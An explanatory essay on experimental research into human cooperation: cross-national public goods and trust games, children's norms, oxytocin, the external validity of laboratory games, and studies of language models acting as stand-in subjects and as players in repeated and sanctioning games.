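Full cooperation leaves every player richer in a standard public goods game, but in this game it leaves both players $30 poorer, and the benefit goes to the climate. Neither player can free ride on the other's sacrifice, because a defector gets $100 whatever the other player does. A player who gives up $30 also achieves nothing unless the other does the same, whereas each token put into an ordinary fund does some good regardless of what the others do.

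Expectations therefore matter even to people with no wish to repay a kindness. Suppose a player values each donated dollar as much as *v* dollars of their own, and believes that the other player will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating costs $30 and brings an expected benefit worth 400*vp*, so it is worthwhile if *v* is above 0.075/*p*. This threshold is about 16 cents for a player who expects 47 per cent of others to cooperate, and 11 cents for one who expects 69 per cent. People who expected more cooperation did cooperate more, but this link was much stronger in Finland than in Egypt. More altruistic, patient and educated people also cooperated more, while gender and age made no difference on average.

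Participants had little money at stake. In 11 countries the choice was hypothetical. In the other 114, the researchers would carry out the decisions of a tenth of participants in one randomly chosen country. Each choice therefore had roughly a 1 in 1,140 chance of being carried out, so cooperating cost less than 3 cents on average. The researchers had also tried letting people contribute any amount, but dropped that version because participants in some countries had trouble understanding it.

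People underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86 per cent cooperated, but the average guess was 47.6 per cent. Some of this pessimism may come from people who didn't know and guessed near the middle of the scale. In the 2025 analysis, more than half of participants cooperated in 121 countries, so guesses near 50 per cent would look pessimistic nearly everywhere. But guesses also seem to have been too low in at least three of the other four countries, where half or fewer cooperated and a guess of 50 per cent would not have been too low.

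Before the game, the researchers told a random half of participants that most people in the world see climate change as a serious problem. This raised expectations and modestly increased cooperation, according to SAFE's *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good is high* (2026), a summary from Andre's research institute. The message contained no information about how many people cooperate. It may have worked by correcting expectations or by making the cause seem more worthwhile.

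Cooperation ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to over 90 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and was higher in richer countries (a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of income per person). Andre and colleagues suggest that willingness to cooperate with strangers may help an economy, for example by making trade easier, but do not claim to have shown this. Wealth could also make cooperation easier, since a sum with the same purchasing power everywhere is a much larger share of a poor person's income. Within countries, cooperators' incomes were about 25 per cent higher than defectors'.

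### Compatriots and foreigners

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) used a more conventional game with 18,411 people. Each player had 10 units of money and could give any number of them to a partner, who received double. Players made twelve decisions, each with a new partner. Four partners were from the player's own country, four were from other countries, and four were of unstated nationality.

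On average, people gave 41 per cent of their units. National averages ranged only from 34 per cent in Japan to 49 per cent in Bolivia, and countries often ranked differently than in the climate experiment. Egyptians gave slightly more than Germans, though Germans were three times as likely to cooperate for the climate. Across the 42 countries, the climate results account for about 9 per cent of the variation in Romano and colleagues' results. The climate results have no correlation with the country estimates from a 2022 meta-analysis by Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues, which covered more than 1,500 studies and found no significant differences between societies. Andre and colleagues point out that those studies used many different designs and mostly tested students. That is a good reason to prefer experiments with a single design, but their results also differ on which countries are cooperative.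 A low score in the climate game may partly reflect doubts about a climate charity.

Results on compatriots were more uniform. People gave compatriots an average of 0.22 standard deviations more than they gave other partners, and the difference was significant in 39 of the 42 countries. This favouritism varied far more between individuals in the same country (a standard deviation of 1.25) than between countries (0.13). It was slightly weaker among people with more education.

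Romano and colleagues tested whether people favour compatriots to protect their reputation at home. They told players that half of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym. Players gave more in those choices, but the increase was about the same for every kind of partner. They also expected more from compatriots, which may better explain the favouritism. Most of the choices were hypothetical, but when the researchers paid a random share of players in Brazil, India and Poland, neither cooperation nor favouritism changed significantly.

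Van Lange and Bergmann (2026), in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, see favouritism of this kind as the start of a longer process. They argue that two individuals can cooperate fairly easily because each can respond directly to one particular person, empathise with them and feel safe with them. Members of different groups, however, begin with a vague mistrust and favour their own side. When the other side notices this, it has evidence for its own distrust. If the groups also compete or feel threatened, distrust can turn into hostility.

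The 42-country experiment supports only the first step. Its participants acted as individuals and could not harm anyone, and their behaviour reflected a wish to favour compatriots rather than to hurt foreigners. Testing whether favouritism leads to conflict would require experiments in which groups deal with each other repeatedly.

### Villages and local norms

Anthropologists took the games to small societies partly to see whether local customs affect how people play. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 that cooperation varied widely among them, and that people cooperated more where they traded more in markets and where their livelihoods depended more on working together. The Orma, herders in Kenya, recognised the public goods game as a version of *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for a school or road. They called it the harambee game and contributed 58 per cent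 of their money on average.

Individuals within a society also differ greatly. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras. Anonymous groups of five from the same village played ten rounds, with 12 lempiras each per round and an MPCR of 0.4. Participants were paid between 98 and 290 lempiras in total, in a region where people typically earn about 50 a day.

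Contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, a much smaller decline than in most laboratory groups. Players did not know how many rounds there would be, which may have helped keep contributions up. The number who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave everything barely changed. Of those who started at or above the first-round average, 31 per cent finished below it, while only 18 per cent of those who started below it finished at or above it.

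The researchers conclude that players settle early into high or low giving, and that groups can tip from one to the other. They estimate that a village had an even chance of finishing high if about 60 per cent of its players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round. The evidence that individuals are consistent is strong, but the evidence for tipping is weaker. A village with many generous players in round one would probably have many in round ten even if nobody influenced anyone else. Players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras also tended to raise their contributions, and those who gave more tended to lower them, which would narrow the gap between them.

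Estimates of how much players influenced each other depend on the method. In one of Papamichalis and colleagues' models, what groupmates gave in the previous round had no significant effect on a player's contribution. In another, a player gave about 1 lempira more for each extra lempira in the groupmates' average. The second model relied on groupmates' contributions from two rounds earlier, which the player's own past contributions could have affected.

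Personal characteristics explained little of the variation in giving. Men gave about 0.6 lempiras more than women, and each additional friend in the village was associated with only 0.03 lempiras more. People who were short of food gave about as much as others. After the researchers accounted for such characteristics, most of the remaining variation was between individuals rather than between villages.

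Norms may still help explain differences between societies. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* compares data from several large cross-cultural studies. Societies that cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma had stricter norms against overusing a shared resource, but they did not value unselfishness more. People may learn what their society expects in particular situations without learning to be more unselfish in general.

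### How children learn to cooperate

If people learn local norms, children from different societies should become less alike as they grow up. In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* (2026), Amir, Ahl and colleagues studied 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the urban United States, Canada, Peru and rural Uganda, and among the Shuar of Ecuador, who hunt and garden. They measured the children's fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty, and asked 163 other children and 86 adults from the same communities how people ought to behave.

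Younger children tended to be self-interested in every society studied, according to Boston College's account of the study. In middle childhood, behaviour moved towards the norms of each community. The researchers also identified three strategies: taking as much as possible, cooperating in general, and cooperating depending on what the partner had done. The frequency of each strategy varied with age and between societies. The third resembles the conditional cooperation of adults in public goods games. The sample averages only about nine children per year of age in each society, so it can show broad trends better than the age at which a change happens.

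Children also enforce norms of fairness. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (McAuliffe, Bangayan and Callaghan, 2025) reports that children in all six societies punished other children who shared unfairly, and some gave up rewards of their own to do so. Canadian and American children punished more when they didn't have to give up rewards. Ugandan children punished selfishness more when they did have to, which is hard to explain if the sacrifice is all that matters.

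### Social value orientation

Psychologists measure stable differences in how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others, which they call social value orientation. A typical test asks people to choose between several ways of dividing points with a stranger, for example 480 each, 540 for themselves and 280 for the stranger, or 480 for themselves and 80 for the stranger. A prosocial person takes the equal split and an individualist takes the 540. A competitor takes the last option, giving up 60 points to finish 400 ahead of the stranger.

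According to Van Lange and Bergmann, most people are prosocial, and prosocial people cooperate more in both public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas. In 2009, Daniel Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman combined 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between prosocial orientation and cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 in hypothetical games and 0.23 when participants played for money, so orientation explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in paid games. People may find it easier to act as the kind of person they think they are when no money is at stake.

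Many people are considerate when it requires little sacrifice. In one test, a person chooses from a set of items such as two green apples and a red one. People who think nobody will choose after them take the red apple about half the time. When someone else will choose next, 70 per cent or more take a green one, which leaves the next person a choice of colour. They do this less often if they strongly prefer the red apple.

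Tests of a trait predict behaviour in a game better when they resemble the game. Lottery choices are poor predictors of who will trust a stranger. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Fairley and colleagues that instead measured attitudes to risk using choices about people. First movers said how much they would send if none, one, two, three or all four of their possible partners were trustworthy. Risk attitudes estimated from these answers predicted how much they sent in an ordinary trust game. However, a test this similar to the game explains less about why people trust.

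### Is cooperation intuitive?

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed in 2012 that people's first impulse is to cooperate. They argued that people bring a habit of cooperating from daily life, and notice only on reflection that a one-shot game with strangers is different. They had groups of four play a public goods game once, telling some people to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. Among those who obeyed, the hurried people contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money than those who waited.

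In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. Among people who obeyed the time limits, the hurried group again gave more, by 10.4 points. But 66 per cent of the hurried group took too long, while 7.5 per cent of the other group answered too soon. With everyone included, the hurried group gave 0.4 points less than the other group in the replication, but 8.6 points more in the original study.

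In experiments on time pressure, excluding participants who disobey the timing instructions can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and give 60 per cent of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 40 per cent, whatever the instructions. Excluding the slow people from the hurried group leaves an average of 60 per cent. Nearly everyone obeys an instruction to wait 10 seconds, so the other group averages about 50 per cent. The hurried group then seems 10 percentage points more generous, although time pressure has changed nobody's decision.

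Including everyone avoids this bias but makes a real effect harder to detect. If hurrying raised contributions by 10 points among the third who obeyed and had no effect on the rest, the overall difference would be only about 3.4 points. The replication is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but weaker evidence against a small one.

Other methods have not provided reliable support for the idea that intuition makes people more cooperative. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, including some experiments that distracted or tired people instead of hurrying them. They found that intuition had a small positive effect on cooperation, but the effect was not detectable without six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Those instructions may have suggested that participants ought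 to be generous.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and in the bonding of some mammals. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues tested whether it makes people more trusting. Male students took either oxytocin or a placebo as a nasal spray, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. First movers in a trust game could then send 0, 4, 8 or all of their 12 units. Of the 29 who had taken oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of the 29 who had taken the placebo. On average, the oxytocin group sent 17 per cent more.

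A control experiment replaced the second mover with a lottery that offered the same risks. Oxytocin made no difference, so it did not seem to make people bolder in general. Oxytocin also had no effect on how much second movers returned. The researchers concluded that it makes people more willing to accept specifically the risks of dealing with others, which would fit the finding that people dislike betrayal more than bad luck.

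The 2005 oxytocin result became famous, but it rested on 58 first movers and was statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which disregards the possibility that oxytocin reduces trust. Later studies had mixed results. One important difference from those studies is that first and second movers in 2005 had briefly met before they played.

Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr from the original team, addressed both problems in 2020. They registered their plan in advance and tested 677 people, enough to give them more than a 95 per cent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. Some participants had brief contact with the other players, while others had none. In the condition that matched the original experiment, oxytocin had no effect on trust. It seemed to increase trust among people who were distrustful to begin with and had no contact with the other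 players, but the researchers noticed this only after looking at the data and said it needed confirmation. The evidence suggests that oxytocin does not make people in general more trusting.

### Borderline personality disorder

Repeated trust games can also show how a relationship breaks down. People with borderline personality disorder have intense emotions and unstable relationships. In 2008, Brooks King-Casas and colleagues had 55 people with the disorder play as second movers in ten-round games with healthy partners, and compared them with 38 healthy second movers. The first mover had $20 each round, and the experimenters tripled any amount the first mover sent.

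As the game went on, first movers sent less to partners with the disorder than to healthy ones, because the two groups responded differently to small transfers. A small transfer often means that the first mover is losing trust. Healthy second movers tended to respond by returning a generous share, to coax their partner into sending more. For example, if they received $12 after a partner sent $4, they might return $8, doubling the partner's money. People with the disorder did this less often, and cooperation did not recover.

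The researchers also scanned the second movers' brains, focusing on the anterior insula, which responds to pain, disgust and unfair treatment. In healthy people, it was more active when they received a small transfer and also when they returned little themselves. In people with the disorder, its activity varied with what they returned but not with what they received. King-Casas and colleagues suggest that these people did not register a small transfer as a breach of what partners normally expect of each other, and so saw nothing to repair. The behaviour is consistent with this explanation, but the scans cannot show whether the weak response caused the failure to coax. Someone who has learned to expect little from others may not be surprised by a small transfer, and may also see no point in being generous to win back a partner's trust.

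## Do the games predict behaviour outside the laboratory?

Researchers who compare patients, countries or age groups by how they play usually want to learn about behaviour outside the game too. A person who is generous in a game may also be generous elsewhere, and a rule that raises contributions in the laboratory may also raise them in a town or a firm. Either can be true without the other. Suppose Ann contributes 12 tokens in a game and Ben contributes 4, but Ben gives more than Ann to the local school. The game is a poor guide to which of them is more generous. But if publishing names makes both of them give more, in the game and to the school, the experimental result about publishing names also holds outside the laboratory.

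### The dispute over realism

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that laboratory games probably exaggerate how much people care about others. In their model, a person chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

U = M(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + W(*a*, *v*)

where W is the benefit of the money the action brings and M is its moral cost or benefit. The stakes are *v*, the strength of the social norm against the action is *n*, and *s* is how closely other people are watching. Closer scrutiny makes a selfish choice feel worse, so people give more. Higher stakes usually make money matter more relative to morality, so people give less. A typical experiment combines close scrutiny with small sums, and both should increase giving.

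Levitt and List raised two further objections. Players interpret an abstract game through their own experience, so the experimenter does not fully control what game they are playing. The Orma, for example, treated the public goods game as a *harambee*. People who volunteer for experiments may also be unusually eager to cooperate.

Their main example is List's experiment with sports-card dealers, published in 2006. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, much as workers in the gift-exchange game repay high wages. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know that anyone was studying them. When dealers thought that a buyer could not have the card graded, or expected little future business, higher offers hardly improved the quality of the cards.

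Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, accept that conditions matter but deny that field data are more "real" than laboratory data. They write behaviour as Y = *f*(X₁, …, Xₙ), where X₁ might be the wage and the other factors include who the workers are, who is watching and whether they will meet the employer again. The effect of changing the wage generally depends on all the other factors. A result from a card show therefore depends on the conditions there, just as a result from students depends on the conditions in the laboratory. Someone studying how nurses respond to a pay rise cannot assume that either result applies.

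That argument is a good answer to anyone who ranks field evidence above laboratory evidence in general, but it gives no reason to expect a particular laboratory result to hold in a particular place. Falk and Heckman also point out that experimenters can vary scrutiny, stakes and participants to see how much each matters, and many have done so.

### Scrutiny, stakes and students

The best-known evidence on scrutiny comes from the dictator game. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in 1994 that 46 per cent of players gave away at least $3 of their $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 16 per cent when the experimenters could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List note that other researchers' data cast doubt on this result. They also cite an experiment in which a picture of eyes on the computer screen raised the share of people who gave anything from 55 to 88 per cent. However, Stefanie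 Northover and colleagues found in a 2017 meta-analysis that such pictures do not make people more generous. Scrutiny may matter less in the trust game because first movers also hope to get money back. Johnson and Mislin found no significant effect of double-blind procedures in that game.

Higher stakes make people give away a smaller share in some games. When Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues raised the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100, the median gift fell from 40 to 20 per cent, though the dollar amount rose from $4 to $20. Another experiment found no difference between $10 and $40. In Slovakia, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth raised the sum in an ultimatum game from 60 koruna to 1,500, about eight days' wages, and people became less likely to reject a low share. But workers in a gift-exchange game still repaid high wages with more effort when the stakes equalled three months' income.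 Small stakes may therefore exaggerate the share people give away, but they do not seem to be the reason people reciprocate. Falk and Heckman add that most everyday decisions involve small sums, so experiments with very high stakes could be less representative.

Most of the evidence suggests that using students as subjects does not make people look too generous. In an experiment by Fehr and List, chief executives in Costa Rica were much more trusting and trustworthy than students, though Levitt and List suggest that the sums may have been trivial to the executives. Frigau, Medda and Pelligra (2019), in *From the Field to the Lab*, found that students and a representative sample of the population behaved in broadly similar ways in simple dictator games. In Johnson and Mislin's trust game replications, students returned less than other adults.

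Student volunteers might still differ from other students. Researchers can check this at the University of Zurich, which asks all its students every semester whether they want to give to two funds that help fellow students. Armin Falk, Stephan Meier and Christian Zehnder reported in 2013 that students who took part in experiments were no more likely to give than those who did not. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman even found that volunteers in a dictator game gave less than students they had asked to take part during class.

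### From a person's play to their conduct

A game may fail to identify which people are generous even if student volunteers are, on average, no more generous than other people. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier compared students' donations in an experiment with their earlier and later donations to the same charities. They found some correlation, but students who had never given to the charities before gave them 60 per cent of the money they had in the experiment.

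Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, made a broader comparison between behaviour in games and behaviour outside them. In London, 363 people came to the laboratory on three days. On the first day, they reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven one-shot games, including trust games and a public goods game. On the third, they did an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins. As they left, a research assistant asked each of them for help or money, and the participants did not know that this was part of the study. The 2015 draft reports their responses.

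| Request | Participants | Share who agreed or gave money |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that only one of the 40 correlations between a game and a response to these requests was statistically significant, and it did not survive a correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 40. The games also poorly predicted what people said they had done in the past. Yet most correlations between decisions in different games were significant, so people were fairly consistent across games.

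These results rule out a close link between the games and the requests, but not a weak one. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.14 in the review of earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez published with their experiment. With 50 people in a situation, a true correlation of that size would be statistically significant only about one time in six. About 40 per cent of the correlations in the review were significant, far more than the 5 per cent expected by chance, although researchers may have left weak results unpublished. Even if 0.14 is accurate, play in a typical game accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour outside the laboratory.

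The games may predict behaviour outside the laboratory poorly in part because they leave out details that affect what people do. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested this by making a dictator game more like a request for charity in the street. They replaced the student recipient with someone in real need, then had players earn the money first, and then had them face the person asking. With each change, the game became a much better predictor of whether the same people gave to a charity collector on campus, but no better at predicting who would look up volunteering opportunities in response to an email. Tailoring a game in this way helps researchers predict one kind of conduct, but the results also suggest that no single game measures how prosocial a person is in general.

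### Borrowers, foresters and fishermen

The more successful studies have mostly compared behaviour in a game with similar behaviour outside it. Karlan (2005), in *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, studied 864 members of a lending programme in Ayacucho, Peru. Most were poor women with small businesses, and each was partly responsible for the debts of others in her group. They played a trust game in which each player had three coins and the experimenter doubled whatever the first mover sent. A year later, Karlan checked the lender's records.

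Second movers who had returned more were better borrowers. Those who returned half of what they received were 7.4 percentage points less likely to default than those who returned a quarter, and 6.1 points less likely to have left the programme because of default or poor discipline. About 25 per cent of members overall left for these reasons. The link between the game and borrowing is unsurprising, because returning money to someone who has sent it is much like repaying a loan.

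First movers who sent more coins were worse clients. Those who sent all three were about 15 points more likely to leave because of default or discipline than those who sent none, and their voluntary savings were lower by about 70 per cent of the average member's savings. First movers who sent three coins got back only 2.5 on average, and first movers often announced "Voy a jugar" ("I am going to play") as they handed over their coins. Karlan concluded that the amount sent partly measured a taste for gambling. If it had measured trust, those who sent more should also have saved more, because members could lose their savings if others defaulted.

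The same borrowers also played a public goods game, which did not predict repayment. Each had one coin to keep or contribute, and everyone received two coins if at least 80 per cent contributed. Because of this threshold, even a selfish player might contribute, so a contribution revealed little about a person's willingness to sacrifice for the group.

In Ethiopia, a public goods game helped explain how well groups managed shared forests. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) covers 49 of these groups. The researchers used a contribution table to identify conditional cooperators and counted young trees to measure the condition of each group's forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests. Conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling for people who broke the rules, which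 plausibly explains the link.

In *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, a later study of forests in Ethiopia, Rustagi found benefits only for young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, and not for conifers, which cattle avoid. If groups with civic-minded members simply had better soil or more rain, their conifers should have done better too. Rustagi concluded that a group needs both formal rules and members willing to enforce them.

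*A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) compared people who shared open fishing grounds in Brazil. It measured how much each person exploited the stock by the size of the mesh in their nets or the holes in their shrimp traps, since larger openings let young animals escape. People who contributed more in a public goods game used larger openings. So did people who were more patient in a separate test, and cooperativeness and patience were distinct traits. Patience matters because the reward for sparing young shrimp comes later.

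These three studies measured behaviour that had built up over months or years. A borrower makes many payments, and a forest's condition depends on thousands of decisions about grazing and patrols, so chance influences partly cancel out. By contrast, a single decision about whether to lend a phone in London may depend on whether the person is late for a train. Participants in Peru and Ethiopia also played with people from their own communities, so their choices may have reflected what they expected of their neighbours as much as their own character. Karlan found no sign that the game predicted repayment better when partners belonged to the same lending group, but the estimate was imprecise.

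A game may fail to predict behaviour even when it resembles that behaviour and people play it with familiar partners. In 2012, Maarten Voors and colleagues compared how villagers in Sierra Leone played a game with how much they contributed to a real community project, and found no correlation. Researchers may also notice a resemblance only after they find a correlation, and explain away the lack of one by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour.

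In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) analysed published papers and surveyed experimental economists to record what behaviour specialists expect each game to predict. The economists surveyed most often linked the trust game with finance and with social and household life, and the public goods game with areas such as environmental policy and taxation. The cases from Peru, Ethiopia and Brazil fit these expectations well, but helping a stranger with boxes does not. The expectations may be wrong, but researchers can now test them without choosing the comparison after seeing the results.

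### From laboratory effects to field effects

Researchers can more easily test whether an effect found in the laboratory also occurs outside it, because they can change the same thing in both settings. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier used the Zurich student funds to test conditional cooperation in 2004. They truthfully told some students that 64 per cent of students had recently given, and others that 46 per cent had given on average over a longer period. About 77 per cent of the first group gave to at least one fund, compared with about 75 per cent of the second.

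The effect was in the expected direction, but small. The figure given to the first group for others' giving was 18 percentage points higher, but the group's own giving was only about 2 points higher, or roughly 0.1 points for each point. That is about a quarter of the response in Fischbacher and Gächter's contribution tables, filled in by students in the same city. The two results are not strictly comparable, because students who already had a firm idea of how many others gave would not have fully believed that a single figure described the current semester, and many students had a settled habit of always or never giving. The information mainly affected those who had given only some of the time.

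Making behaviour visible has had larger effects. In 2013, Erez Yoeli and colleagues reported an experiment on blackout prevention, a public good, in California. Residents could contribute by letting a power company reduce their air conditioning when demand was high. The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of residential buildings. Some sheets asked for a name and flat number, while others asked for a code that neighbours could not link to a resident. Among 2,413 residents, participation was three times as high when the sheets asked for names, and the effect was more than four times that of a $25 payment.

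A larger experiment applied the same idea to voting. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that listed whether they and their neighbours had voted in past elections and promised an update after this one. Turnout was 37.8 per cent among people who received this letter and 29.7 per cent among those who received no letter. These results fit the laboratory evidence on reputation and support Levitt and List's claim that people behave better when others are watching. However, they weaken the conclusion that being watched makes behaviour in a laboratory unrealistic, since neighbours and colleagues observe much of what people do in ordinary life.

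When workers can see each other, they may cooperate in ways that benefit their colleagues rather than their employer. Levitt and List describe a British fruit farm where each worker's pay depended on how fast they picked compared with the others, so fast workers reduced everyone else's pay. Workers held back for their colleagues' sake only when those colleagues could see them.

Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, compared laboratory and field results from 12 sets of matched studies on subjects such as voting and bribery. The effects in the two settings had a rank correlation of 0.73, meaning that treatments with larger effects in one tended to have larger effects in the other. This is far higher than the average correlation of 0.14 for individual conduct, but it is a correlation between treatment effects,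 which are averaged over many people. Averaging removes most of the personal quirks that make one individual hard to predict.

Coppock and Green warn that the correlation of 0.73 may be too high, because researchers choose which studies to compare and may be more likely to publish comparisons in which the laboratory and field results agree. A high rank correlation also does not mean that effects are the same size in both settings. If every effect in the field were a quarter of its size in the laboratory, the rank correlation would be perfect, but a town that relied on the laboratory figures would expect four times the benefit it received.

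## What happens when AI systems play these games?

Researchers use AI systems in these games in three ways. Some use them as stand-ins for human subjects, since simulated participants are cheap and always available. Others study how AI systems treat other players, because companies now sell systems that shop, schedule and negotiate for their users. In some experiments, people play the game while an AI system decides how to divide the money.

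### Stand-ins for human subjects

Most simulated participants are language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue the text they are given. To run a game, a researcher sends the model a prompt that describes the rules and requests a decision. In the public goods prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the model has $20 and three fellow players, and its payoff is what it keeps plus half of everything the group contributes. It must answer with a whole number. In a repeated game, the researcher's software adds each round's results to the prompt and requests another decision. The model receives no money, so every choice is hypothetical.

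In an early test, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues had the model GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background. They put a different persona into each prompt so that the answers would vary as people's do. They concluded that GPT-4's trust closely resembled people's, but the match looks looser in their own figures. GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average when the second mover could return money and $6.3 when the second mover could not. By Cox's measure, the chance of repayment therefore accounts for only 9 per cent of what GPT-4 sent, compared with about 39 per cent for people.

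Later tests have been less encouraging. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models, all free to download and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. They played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with an MPCR of 0.4. Of the eleven models with enough data, eight started close to the human level of about half the endowment, but none finished near the human level. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three showed no change, and only one contributed less. A simple program that imitates a conditional cooperator came much closer to the human pattern, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent. Allowing punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of nine models, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on it.

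Even when a model behaves as people do in these games, it may be repeating its training text, which probably includes many accounts of the experiments. In one reply printed in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model identifies the public goods game from the instructions alone. Some researchers name the experiment in the prompt, as in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026).

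To separate memory from calculation, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that rejecting an offer earned the responder 40 points. A responder maximizing points should then reject any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models did so reliably, and it was the only one trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. People switch from rejecting to accepting at roughly the same level in the ordinary game, so the model seems to have relied on memory. But Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, which neither memory nor calculation explains.

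Small changes in a prompt can also have large effects. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Changes like this, which leave the information the same, had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content, such as giving the model a selfish persona, had one in 56 of 111. People respond to content too, as when Andreoni described the same payoffs as helping or harming others. But a model that responds so strongly to the order of two options is hard to trust as a stand-in for people.

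Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In five of the eleven models, the average first contribution was nearly the same in all 30 runs, and Qwen3-14B gave half its endowment each time. Real groups include both free riders and conditional cooperators. Four players who each give 10 tokens average the same as two who give 20 and two who give nothing, but they have no free rider to punish and no reason to become discouraged. Personas can add variety, though the results then depend on which personas the researcher chooses.

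*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) makes a more favourable case for using models as stand-ins for human players. Suitably calibrated models reproduced average human cooperation without being given personas. The researchers then preregistered the models' predictions for games that people had not yet played. This use of stand-ins is safer because human experiments can still prove the model wrong.

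### Models as players

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five early models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each. They also matched GPT-4 in a prisoner's dilemma with a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When told that the other player would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round. This earned it the most points, because the program cooperated regardless, and defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 8. But GPT-4 started cooperating again when told that players sometimes make mistakes.

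The researchers also had 195 people play against GPT-4. Both the people and GPT-4 cooperated slightly more often when GPT-4 was prompted to predict the person's move before choosing its own.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which players choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. The players were seven copies of the same model, which could not talk to each other, and they played 15 rounds. The payoffs were unchanged, so each player again earned 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free rode. Reasoning models are those trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

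| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
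| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people in the original experiment mostly punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that training models to reason can make them less cooperative. The models' written explanations seem to support this, since o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. However, *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) warns that such explanations do not reliably show what produced a choice.

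The comparison is also weak. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the researchers ran two of the five versions only once. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, the opposite of what their conclusion implies.

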